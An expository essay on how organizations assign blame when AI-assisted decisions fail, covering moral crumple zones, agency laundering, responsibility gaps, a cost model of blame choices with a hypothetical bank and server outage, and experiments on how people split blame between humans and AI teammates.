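# Blaming the AI or blaming a person: what organizations gain from each when systems fail

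## Cause, fault and liability when an AI system is involved

Banks, hospitals, airlines, armies and public agencies hand parts of their decisions to AI systems, usually with an employee supervising the output. When this work goes wrong, the organization has to explain the failure to customers, regulators, courts or the press. Its attribution is what or whom it says caused the failure. Blaming the AI means naming the system as the cause and leaving out the people who chose it, configured it or relied on it. Blaming the individual means naming one person's error, such as a driver's or a clerk's. Giving an organizational explanation means naming rules, staffing, deadlines, permissions or design choices, for which management is responsible. The choice among these explanations can affect who pays, who loses a job and whether anyone repairs the system.

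In a hypothetical case, a bank licenses a model from a software company to score loan applications and recommend refusing those below a cutoff. A loan officer makes the final decision. The software company trained the model on old loans, few of them to self-employed people, so it scores the self-employed too low even when their tax returns show ample income. The officer has those tax returns, but she gets 90 files a day and has about five minutes for each. She has to write a page of justification to override a recommended refusal but can accept one with a single click. Over six months, she accepts the model's recommendations to refuse 300 people who met the bank's own lending criteria.

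The bank can now give three truthful explanations. The first is that the model's scores were wrong. The second is that the officer approved 300 refusals with the contrary evidence in front of her. The third is that the bank's procedures made it harder to disagree with the model than to agree with it, and nobody at the bank tested the model on self-employed applicants before using it.

The software company is the developer, the organization that builds an AI model or a product based on one. The bank is the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use in its work. (A bank that built its own model would be both.) The officer is the operator, the person who uses or supervises the system when it fails. She is also a human in the loop, because no refusal takes effect until she approves it. The low scores are a model flaw, because another bank with the same model and similar customers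 would get them too.

### Three senses of "responsible"

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, borrow a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the employer pays for the lost lives and property. The captain caused the wreck and was at fault for it. The employer did neither, but is still liable. A person can also cause harm without being at fault. If the captain drank because of extreme clinical anxiety, the drinking still caused the wreck, but the captain may have lacked the capacity that blame requires.

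*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a test for causation from legal theory. A condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. At the bank, a low score and the officer's click together suffice for a refusal. Neither suffices alone, because the rules require the click and she would have lent the money if the score had not been low. Three other conditions together suffice for her click: the five minutes per file, the page of justification and her willingness to go along. By this test, the model, the officer and the procedures are all causes of the refusal.

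Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, define blame as causation plus faulty action, which the law sorts into intentional, reckless and negligent. Porter and colleagues take the usual view that an AI system can be a cause but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Whether the officer is at fault depends on what she knew and what she could have done. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty is appropriate only if the person can practically carry it out with the support available, and the five minutes the bank allowed may not be enough to check a tax return.

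Liability means having to pay compensation or face punishment, and the law can impose it on a party that did nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues favor such strict liability for some AI harms because it puts the cost on whoever is best placed to prevent them. Under strict liability, the rejected applicants might have a claim even if no one at the bank or the software company had been careless.

The causal test does not rank the causes it finds. Porter and colleagues adopt it partly because this lets them avoid the old dispute over which cause matters most. A bank that has to issue a two-sentence statement must choose which causes to name. Evidence can rule out false causes, but it often leaves several true ones, and the bank can then pick among them according to its interests.

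### Blaming the computer

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, described one such choice in 1996. Computers had taken over tasks that people in responsible positions used to perform, so when a task went wrong, it was natural to blame the computer instead of a person. She worried that once people have one explanation, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated." She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays an active causal part but has no intentions.

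Nissenbaum paired this with what she called the problem of many hands. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions. Different teams write different modules, the modules depend on other firms' software, and the hardware can also fail. The people nearest to a mishap often did not make the decisions that led to it. Machine learning involves still more people, because one firm may train a general-purpose model that a second firm adapts and a third uses. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, which affects how much weight to give the excuse that "nobody can know".

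They also describe a subtler way of blaming the machine. Suppose engineers find that a tumor detector is 94% accurate, and in use it errs at exactly the expected rate. The engineers can truthfully answer every complaint by saying that the model performs as promised, but that answer leaves out the fact that somebody decided 94% was good enough.

Cooper and colleagues also note that makers of robots and autonomous vehicles sometimes escape liability by blaming the human in the loop. They cite Tesla's handling of accidents involving its Autopilot feature.

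### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) named this direction of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is an operator who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish begins with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but one of her most detailed cases is a nuclear accident that involved automation and no AI.

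At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's primary cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and backup pumps started. Then a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The pipes that should have brought in more water were blocked because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed the position of those valves.

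The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. With alarms going off, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

News coverage drew on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. It centered on the operators. Two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error." An Associated Press story on the regulator's report mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end.

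It later came out that the clogged pipe had given trouble for weeks and that management had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it. Managers had also told workers to test valves and document the tests in a way that cut corners and saved money. A presidential commission traced the accident to systemic problems but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures."

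Elish does not deny that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that the "human" in "human error" nearly always means the operator and hardly ever the designer or the manager. She also thinks the blame can fall on the operator without anyone intending it. In aviation, she argues, the rules alone can cause this. Under American certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system left that can have failed. Similarly, because the loan officer could have overruled the model, every bad refusal can count as hers.

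Elish studies a few well-known accidents and the headlines about them, so her evidence shows that moral crumple zones form, but not how often. She also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, and the technician repeated the dose. The blame went to the software and the manufacturer. Elish argues that this was because the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, the machine plainly failed to work as designed, and the press took up the story only after months of inquiry. Even so, a New York Times headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake," and Nissenbaum used the same accidents to show how having many programmers and executives behind a product hides the responsibility of particular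 people.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does, whereas Nissenbaum and Elish both assume that somebody deserves blame and that it has been misdirected. Matthias reasoned that we hold makers and operators responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes its own rules while it runs, so they cannot in principle predict its behavior, and it is unfair to hold them responsible for it. Society can give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

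Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that there are too many responsible people, not too few. Anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. His example is a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver may deserve no blame, but the parents can demand an account from him, and it would be callous of him to dismiss them. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, he can escape blame by showing that he took due care. With an autonomous lorry, engineers, testers, compliance officers and users could all be in the driver's position. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions, not as a proof. His reply also partly changes the subject, since Matthias could accept that all these people owe an answer and still hold that none of them is to blame.

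When an organization offers an excuse, the more pressing issue is whether the failure was unforeseeable or nobody checked for it. Rubel and colleagues count a party as having had access to a fact if the party could have learned it under reasonable conditions. By that standard, the bank cannot claim the failure was unforeseeable, because a trial on a few hundred self-employed applicants would have exposed the flaw.

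### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues are interested in what a responsible party does with a process that stands between it and the outcome. In their example, a department chair wants to abolish a subfield and has the power to do it. To avoid a fight she hands the question to a committee whose members she knows will vote her way, and she tells the losers that the committee decided. A party launders its agency, on their definition, when:

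1. it is morally responsible for some domain;
2. it gives a process, person or other entity a causal part in that domain;
3. it vouches for that process, openly or by implication, as neutral, relevant or reliable;
4. it thereby obscures its own causal part; and
5. it therefore fails to account properly for what happens.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If a chair sets up the same committee because she believes in department democracy, and gets the same vote, she owes her colleagues an explanation of why she set it up and can give a truthful one.

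Their public-sector case is the Houston school district, which dismissed teachers based on scores from a proprietary program. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of student progress. Student progress is different from how much a given teacher contributed to it, so the authors argue that the dismissed teachers got a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs. The authors add that a company can launder its agency by claiming a responsibility gap. If a toymaker sells a learning robot without fully testing whether it can knock over a toddler, and then says after an injury that the learning process was opaque, it hides its own decision to sell the robot. The authors leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist.

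The four ideas send blame to different places, and at the bank they would look quite different.

| Idea | Where the blame goes | Who is spared | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming the computer | The machine | The people who built, bought or relied on it | The bank announces that the model malfunctioned |
| Moral crumple zone | The nearest operator | The technology and the people who designed and managed it | The bank fires the officer and keeps the model and the five-minute files |
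| Responsibility gap | Nowhere | No one, since by hypothesis no one deserves blame | The developer argues that no one could have predicted the scores |
| Agency laundering | A process that the responsible party put in place | That party | Managers who want fewer self-employed borrowers buy a model they expect to refuse them, and call its scores neutral |

People can blame the computer through an honest mistake, and even victims do it when they cannot tell whom else to blame. Agency laundering also directs blame at the machine, but it requires a party that is accountable for the outcome and has vouched for the process.

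### Telling a convenient explanation from a biased one

These ideas can't settle whether a particular attribution is wrong, because an explanation that suits the organization may also be true. In any given case, it helps to ask what the organization said, who gained from it, and what an independent inquiry found. An attribution is biased only if it departs from the evidence in the speaker's favor. It becomes scapegoating when it blames a less culpable target in a way that protects a more culpable one.

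The public explanation for the Three Mile Island accident was operator error. The plant's management gained from this explanation, and so did the regulator, since one of its officials judged that valve maintenance at nuclear plants was under-regulated. The presidential commission confirmed the operators' mistakes but also found systemic causes behind them. The public explanation was accurate about the operators but biased because it left out those causes. Elish quotes the headlines and not the press releases, so some of the bias may have come from the newspapers.

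Suppose the invented bank blames the model, and examiners give the same 300 files to officers who have half an hour for each. If those officers approve most of the applicants, the bank's statement is biased because it leaves out a cause the bank controlled. Suppose instead that the software company had falsely assured the bank in writing that it had tested the model on self-employed applicants, and that its software never showed the tax returns to the officer. The same statement would then be largely accurate, and the bank would benefit from it just as much.

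## Theory: when each explanation is the cheaper one

How much an organization gains from an explanation depends on several costs, and a small model can add them up. The expected cost of an attribution *a* is

C(a) = L(a) + R(a) + S(a) + F(a) + q(a)P

L stands for legal payments, such as damages and fines. R is lost goodwill among customers or voters. S is lost sales or contracts for the AI. F is the cost of the fixes that the explanation commits the organization to. For example, a company that blames understaffing will have to hire people. In the last term, q is the probability that someone credibly contradicts the explanation, and P is what the organization then loses. The organization picks the explanation with the lowest total.

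### One outage at two firms

Suppose an online retailer uses a vendor's AI agent to manage its servers. One night the agent proposes a faulty change to the checkout system. The retailer's rules require one engineer's approval, and the engineer on duty approves the change within seconds. The vendor's default settings let the agent change every server at once, so the shop goes down for six hours. The agent, the engineer, the vendor's default settings and the retailer's approval rules all contributed. The table gives invented costs, in millions of dollars, for each explanation the vendor or the retailer might give.

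| Who explains | Cause named | L | R | S | F | q × P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The AI | 2 | 3 | 20 | 5 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 31 |
| Vendor | The engineer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 13 |
| Vendor | Its own default settings | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 17 |
| Retailer | The AI | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 7 |
| Retailer | The engineer | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 11 |
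| Retailer | Its own approval rules | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 14 |

The vendor does best by blaming the engineer, and the retailer does best by blaming the AI. Most of the difference comes from S, the loss from other customers who may cancel if they hear that the agent is unreliable. This would cost the vendor $20 million and the retailer nothing. A bad default setting worries those customers less because the vendor can change it in a day.

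Legal payments depend less on which explanation the retailer gives. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, so the retailer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the engineer. *The temptations of scapegoating* (2019), a law review article, explains the doctrine as a way to stop employers from shifting blame like this. The retailer hopes to save $1 million by blaming the AI, because it could then recover some of its losses from the vendor.

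The retailer also loses slightly less goodwill by blaming the AI. *Romance of leadership and evaluation of organizational failure* describes an experiment in which people blamed leaders more for a bad outcome when told it had internal causes, such as employees, than when told it had external ones. The difference was larger when the victims were customers. The retailer's customers probably see a purchased AI as an external cause. The vendor's customers see it as internal, so the vendor's R of 3 may be too low, but a higher figure would only give the vendor more reason to blame the engineer.

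The engineer has messages, colleagues and perhaps a lawyer to help her dispute the blame, so q is 0.4 for blaming her. The AI cannot object, so q is 0.1 for blaming it, assuming the vendor stays quiet to keep the retailer as a customer. If the vendor were willing to publish its records, that q might rise to 0.5, and either explanation would then cost the retailer the same.

### What logs and investigators change

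Complete logs would change the retailer's choice more easily than the vendor's. Without the risk of contradiction, blaming the AI costs the retailer 6 and blaming the engineer costs it 7. Suppose the logs show that the agent marked its change as risky and the engineer approved it anyway, so that q rises to 0.9 for blaming the AI and falls to 0.1 for blaming the engineer. The totals then become 15 and 8, and the retailer blames the engineer.

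Without the risk of contradiction, the vendor's total is 30 if it blames the agent and 9 if it blames the engineer. That risk adds at most P, which is 10, so it cannot close the gap of 21. Even if the logs prove that the agent malfunctioned and the engineer could not have known, the vendor still does better if it blames her and incurs the penalty, for a total of 19. Perfect evidence would change its choice only if P exceeded 21.

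Logs of one night's events also reveal little about why the retailer required only one approval. An outside investigator can ask. If both firms expect an investigation to expose the default settings and the approval rules, q might rise to 0.9 for blaming the AI and for blaming the engineer. The vendor's totals would then be 39 for the AI, 18 for the engineer and 17 for its settings. The retailer's would be 15, 16 and 14. Both firms now prefer the organizational explanation, but only by $1 million, and a slightly larger repair bill would reverse that. (The example leaves out one cost of good records, which is that a plaintiff's lawyers can use them too.)

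### Blame avoidance in politics

Political scientists have studied lost goodwill for decades. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Weaver traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. A benefit cut that saves every taxpayer a few dollars can therefore lose a minister more support among the families who receive less than it wins from everyone else.

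The resulting strategies Weaver lists include keeping an issue off the agenda, scapegoating, passing the buck and switching to the popular side. A later paper from Brookings (2013), a Washington research institute, describes two ways American politicians pass the buck. They can hand a decision to an unelected body, or they can write a trigger into law that automatically makes an unpopular change later. The paper also warns that all such devices have limits and disadvantages. An automated eligibility system resembles the trigger because officials choose the rule once and never have to sign the refusals.

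Hood, in *The Blame Game*, applied the idea to public organizations as a whole. A review published by LSE lists his three types of strategy. Presentational strategies concern how officials describe an event, agency strategies concern who formally makes the decision, and policy or operational strategies concern the procedures people follow. An agency that buys a scoring program can use all three at once. It moves the decision into a contractor's product, replaces its staff's discretion with a fixed procedure, and describes each result as a calculation. The cost model starts after the failure, but Hood's argument implies that organizations set up the explanations that will harm them least long before it. He does not think this is always bad, because blame can also help establish who is responsible.

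Officeholders in a scandal may accept more responsibility only as each defense fails. Hood, Jennings and Copeland call this a "staged retreat" in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, which looked for it in four political scandals in four democracies. The cost model gives the same sequence if q rises over time, because the organization moves to the next cheapest explanation whenever the current one becomes too risky. In interviews reported in *Confront or concede?*, senior figures in the Netherlands and New South Wales responded to the same hypothetical scandals. Staged retreat dominated in New South Wales, where one party usually governs against an opposition, but not in the more consensual Dutch system. How much goodwill an excuse loses therefore depends partly on what the audience expects of people in charge.

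### Handing a decision to someone else

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame people can shed by delegating. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points evenly or choose an unfair split that gave nine points each to himself and player B and one to each of the two receivers. He could also leave the choice to B. One randomly chosen receiver could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

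When A chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Delegating was A's most profitable option, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Players seem to have understood this, since 56% of A players delegated when receivers could punish, but only 17% did when receivers could not. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers never learned to punish the delegator more.

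Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a simple measure of responsibility, which is the share of the total increase in the probability of the unfair outcome that each player's move caused. Based on how often players actually made each choice, the probability was about 39% before anyone moved, 40% after A delegated and 100% after B chose the unfair split. A's share is therefore about 2%. Receivers gave A a larger share, about a quarter, of their punishment of the two players, perhaps because he had passed up the chance to be fair. The measure still predicted punishment better than theories based on dislike of inequality or on intentions.

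In another version, A could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Receivers took 2.98 points from A when the die chose that split and 4.64 when A chose it himself. Delegating to the die shifted some of the blame away from A, but less than delegating to a person did. The effect of delegating to an AI system might fall anywhere between the two, and later experiments used machines as delegates.

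Oexl and Grossman (2013) tested whether blame would also shift to a delegate who could not have prevented the harm. Their dictator could split $20 fairly, split it unfairly or pass the decision to an intermediary, who could only choose which of two receivers got $2 and which got nothing. According to Oexl's doctoral thesis, which includes the study, delegating an unfair split cut the dictator's average punishment from a $2.58 deduction to $1.92 and raised the intermediary's from $0.95 to $1.72. In a second version, the intermediary could only press a button that started a random draw, and the intermediary's punishment barely changed. Delegation again seemed to help the dictator, although the sample was small.

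The first intermediary resembles the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone. Having a choice was enough to attract blame, even though neither option was fair. The retailer's engineer had a better option, since she could have rejected the change, so she should attract blame at least as easily. But the players in these experiments shifted blame by giving up a decision, and nobody offered an explanation afterward. The results are therefore good evidence that blame follows the last person with a choice, but weaker evidence that an organization can shift blame with a press statement.

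### Economic models of scapegoating

Economists have asked how the chance to blame someone changes whom a leader hires. *A Signalling Theory of Scapegoats* (Segendorff, 2000) describes a competent leader who may pick an incompetent co-worker as insurance. If the policy fails, the leader blames the co-worker and keeps a reputation for competence. An incompetent leader picks a competent co-worker, because the insurance is worth less to him than the better results. A companion paper, *Scapegoats and Transparency in Organizations* (Segendorff, 2000), examines the opposite pattern, in which competent leaders choose competent co-workers and incompetent leaders choose incompetent ones, whom they can try to blame. The attempt may fail, and if outsiders can see that it failed, the pattern holds only under an extra condition. In the cost model, P would reflect that visibility.

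*Reputation from Nested Activities* (Ordoñez, 2009) models how the chance to blame workers affects performance. A competent boss can hire an expert for a wage or a nonexpert for nothing. After a failure, he writes a report on the causes, and a "court", such as a board of directors or public opinion, decides whether he or the worker was at fault. An expert makes failure less likely but is harder to blame for it. Being able to blame workers therefore lowers the highest wage a boss will pay for an expert, typically by more in bad times, when failure is likely anyway.

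The workers in this model make no decisions, and Ordoñez notes that the analysis would be the same if the boss rented machines. By that logic, a manager who expects trouble has a reason to buy an AI system that people already think is unreliable.

Winter's *Scapegoats and Optimal Allocation of Responsibility* studies who should bear the punishment if the only aim is to make everyone do their jobs. In his example, three people look for an object in one of 27 boxes, stacked in three layers of three rows and three columns. The most junior person picks the layer, the next picks the row and the boss picks the column. Each can pay a cost *c* to learn the right answer or can guess, and each sees whether the people below have paid. If they open the wrong box, all three are punished. The smallest punishments that get everyone to pay are 1.038*c* for the junior, 1.125*c* for the middle person and 1.5*c*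 for the boss.

Efficient punishment rises with rank. The boss needs the biggest threat of punishment because his slacking does the least damage. If only he guesses, the search fails two times in three, but if the junior guesses, the others see it and guess too, and the search fails 26 times in 27.

The result changes when effort makes little difference, the organization can tolerate some failures and punishing senior people costs more than punishing junior ones. The least expensive scheme then exempts the top ranks and punishes the highest rank still liable most heavily. For three ranks whose tasks each succeed 90% of the time without effort, and an organization that accepts a 10% risk of failure, Winter's formula gives punishments of about 5.8*c* for the bottom rank, 11.1*c* for the middle and nothing for the top. He calls this a scapegoat effect and thinks it resembles the findings of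 many official inquiries. After a series of Israeli army training accidents in the 1990s, journalists wrote of a "Guard Syndrome", in which investigators pushed responsibility down as far as the private at the gate.

People can be weak in ways other than rank. *Who Gets the Blame?* (Yu, 2025) models a leader who faces a systemic failure and can blame himself or a member of a social network whose other members learn from one another. The leader systematically blames people at the edge of the network, plausibly because few others know them well enough to contradict him, which would mean a low q. Contractors and new hires would fit this description better than the engineers everyone relies on.

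### Predictions by role

The theory predicts that a vendor will blame the user or the customer's setup, because S is its largest cost. It also predicts that a vendor will admit a serious model flaw mainly when outsiders already have the evidence and the penalty for denial is high. If vendors often announced serious flaws that nobody else had found, this prediction would be wrong.

The theory predicts that a buyer will blame the AI unless the buyer depends on it. Suppose blaming the agent means switching it off, and the retailer has already let go of the staff who did its work. If switching it off would cost more than $4 million, blaming the engineer is cheaper. The prediction would be wrong if buyers who could easily switch tools blamed their own staff as often as vendors blame users.

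A firm that builds an agent and also uses it to run its own shop has the vendor's legal and repair costs. If it sells no AI to anyone else, blaming the agent and blaming an employee both cost 11 in the example, so it could blame either. Even modest AI sales should tip it toward blaming the employee, and few outsiders can contradict it because it holds all the logs. If AI sellers turn out to blame their own systems for in-house failures about as readily as ordinary buyers do, that would count against this prediction.

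The theory predicts that an agency with an unpopular policy will change its explanation over time. While it is refusing benefits, it gains by attributing each refusal to a neutral calculation. It will also deny that the calculation is faulty, because admitting a flaw means reopening every past decision, which makes F very large. It will start to blame the software or the contractor only after a court or auditor has established the error. It would count against the theory if agencies commonly named the policy choice, and the official who made it, before anyone forced them to.

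For a military that wants to keep a system, S is the loss of the program. That loss is large and secrecy keeps q low, so the military will probably blame an operator's error or a breach of procedure. Under Winter's model, the person named will probably hold a low or middle rank. A service that already wants to cancel a system has an incentive to blame the system instead. The prediction fails if military inquiries regularly fault systems that commanders are fighting to keep.

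Anyone can make these predictions fit by assuming different costs after the fact, so a fair test requires estimating the costs first, from sales, contracts and budgets, and then checking each statement against what investigators found. The most useful cases are probably those in which a vendor and a buyer explain the same failure.

### Where the model is weak

The model treats an organization as one person, but its members face different costs. If the vendor's lawyers looked only at L, they would see no difference between blaming the AI and blaming the engineer, while its sales staff would see a difference of $18 million. Its developers may want a model flaw on the record so they can get the budget to fix it, which makes F a benefit for them. These groups may produce a vague press release, a narrow legal filing and a frank internal review of the same outage. A leader's interests can also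 differ from the firm's. The leaders in Segendorff and the bosses in Ordoñez protect their own reputations, and the manager who chose the agent may prefer to blame the engineer even though blaming the agent would be cheaper for the retailer.

The example also covers only one failure. Suppose blaming the engineer leaves the default settings unchanged, with a 50% chance of another outage that costs the vendor as much as the first. The expected cost of blaming the engineer then rises from 13 to 19.5, which is more than the 17 the vendor would pay to admit the problem and fix it. The vendor could blame the engineer in public and fix the settings quietly, but that would cost 18. A firm that expects to stay in business for years has more reason to be candid than the table shows.

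The goodwill figures may be wrong too. In experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves found that citizens thought better of political executives who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of those who deflected blame. This is evidence against any theory in which deflection costs less. But even if accepting responsibility reduced R to zero in the outage example, the organizational explanation would not become the cheaper one. The vendor's would cost 13, the same as blaming the engineer, and the retailer's would cost 10, compared with 7 for blaming the AI. The remaining costs are repairs and legal payments, which politicians rarely pay personally.

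People do not always choose the option that earns them the most. In Oexl and Grossman's main experiment, dictators earned an expected $7.08 by delegating and $6.25 by choosing an unfair split themselves, but a third still chose it themselves. Oexl suggests that handing a harmful act to someone else may feel wrong.

Some attributions are also sincere. The vendor's staff have watched the agent succeed thousands of times and may suspect the user first. If they do, an honest vendor would issue the same statement as a calculating one. Blaming one person can also be a sensible rule if everyone agrees to it in advance. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models a team whose manager sees only whether a project succeeded and won't blame anyone who wasn't really responsible. If she makes the whole team responsible, she can't tell afterward who should have taken charge,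 so she blames nobody. The members foresee this and do nothing. Making one member responsible solves the problem if the manager cannot blame the others and the named member can get them to help. An engineer who could call in a second reviewer or send the agent's work back to its developers might fit that description, but the retailer's engineer, alone at night with an approval button, does not.

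## Experiments: how people divide blame between a person and a machine

In the outage example, the retailer blames the agent and the vendor blames the engineer. Both are guessing how outsiders will divide responsibility between a person and a machine. Experiments on this question seem to conflict. In one laboratory experiment, people were more generous to someone whose machine had failed than to someone who had failed personally. In four later studies, people held a bank employee more responsible for a shared mistake when the employee's teammate was an AI. Much of the conflict comes from differences in who controlled the task and whom participants could blame.

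### Handing the whole task to a machine

Bartling and Fischbacher's players shed more blame by delegating to a person than to a computerized die. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) compared delegating to a person with delegating to an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the participants. In the experiment, 149 people at a German university solved ten visual logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count for another participant, who earned a bonus if one of those answers, drawn at random, was correct. The agent was another participant for 76 people and the algorithm for the other 73.

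Participants also judged whoever had made this choice for them by adding or deducting up to 40 units, worth €4. They set an amount for each possible case before learning which one had occurred. The table shows the average amounts.

| Agent available | Outcome | Used own answers | Delegated | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Success | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 | 0.720 |
| Person | Failure | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 | 0.559 |
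| Machine | Success | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 | 0.106 |
| Machine | Failure | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Only the last row falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame for a failure to a machine but not to another person. (All the averages are positive, so "blame" here means a smaller bonus.)

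The evidence for that contrast is weak. Feier and colleagues tested each row separately and did not report a test of whether 4.43 is reliably larger than 0.97. Their p-values imply a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison, so the contrast could easily be due to chance. Participants also gave machine users 3.22 extra units after a success, nearly as much as after a failure. They may have approved of using the machine regardless of the outcome.

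The participants did not try to exploit any such leniency. When the agent was a machine, 56.2% delegated, compared with 46.1% when it was a person, but the difference was not significant. They delegated mostly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles themselves.

Delegating to a person made no difference here, but it cut punishment by more than two thirds in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. Their delegates knowingly chose an unfair split, while Feier and colleagues' delegates had only got a puzzle wrong and so had done nothing that deserved punishment. Many errors in AI-assisted work are more like a wrong answer to a puzzle than a deliberately unfair choice.

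### Sharing the task with a machine

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had online participants read about an employee who processed bank loans in a two-member team with either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not establish which member caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, and in most of the studies the other end of the slider stood for the teammate. In some versions they judged another person as the employee, and in others they imagined being the employee themselves.

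| Study | People | The mistake | Person judged | Score with a colleague | Score with an AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified client finances | Another employee | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| 2 | (same) | Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
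| 4 | 601 | Discrimination | Another employee | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | (same) | Discrimination | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

(For the falsified finances, the paper's overview gives 65.6 and a gap of 14.2, but its detailed statistics fit the figures shown here.)

In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, and the severity of the mistake made no difference. But individual answers varied widely around the averages. For the falsified finances, the standard deviation was about 11 points when the teammate was a colleague and 23 when it was an AI. Most participants apparently divided responsibility almost evenly between two humans. With an AI on the team, some must have assigned nearly all of it to the employee, while others still mainly blamed the machine.

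Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister these studies. Without a plan of analysis set in advance, researchers have more freedom to pick the one that gives the best results. But the team released its data and code, and the effect appeared in four separate samples, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one analysis.

### Why the human gets more

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their findings to perceived autonomy, which is how free someone seems to be to choose what to do. People expect an AI to work within limits set by others, so they assume that any discretion belonged to the human. The researchers compare this to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, where they say mechanics under pressure from executives were held less accountable than the executives.

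In the second study, participants also rated how autonomous the two teammates were relative to each other. The employee scored about 71 out of 100 next to an AI and about 53 next to a colleague. In the statistical model, this difference accounts for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point total effect on how participants divided responsibility, and 6.8 points remain unexplained. The researchers also tested two rival explanations. Working with an AI did not make people feel a greater threat to their self-worth. People saw less of a mind in the AI than in a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

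The autonomy explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify the responsibility they had assigned. No study varied how much freedom the AI or the employee had. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest doing this, and think the effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or if strict procedures constrained the employee. The loan officer with five minutes per file is constrained in this way, so the average result may not apply to her once people know her working conditions.

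The finding about minds also seems to conflict with Joo (2024). Across three studies based on realistic cases, *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people who saw a humanlike mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for wrongdoing. The two results are compatible if a humanlike AI gets more blame overall but the same share relative to a teammate. A company that gives its agent a name and a personality might then find the agent easier to blame, as Joo warns in discussing AI as a scapegoat.

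### Who was in control

When a machine acts alone, people tend to judge it more harshly than they would judge a human. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 people read six stories about crashes caused by a driver's mistake and blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports the same pattern in five of six crash scenarios and a sharp reversal in the sixth.

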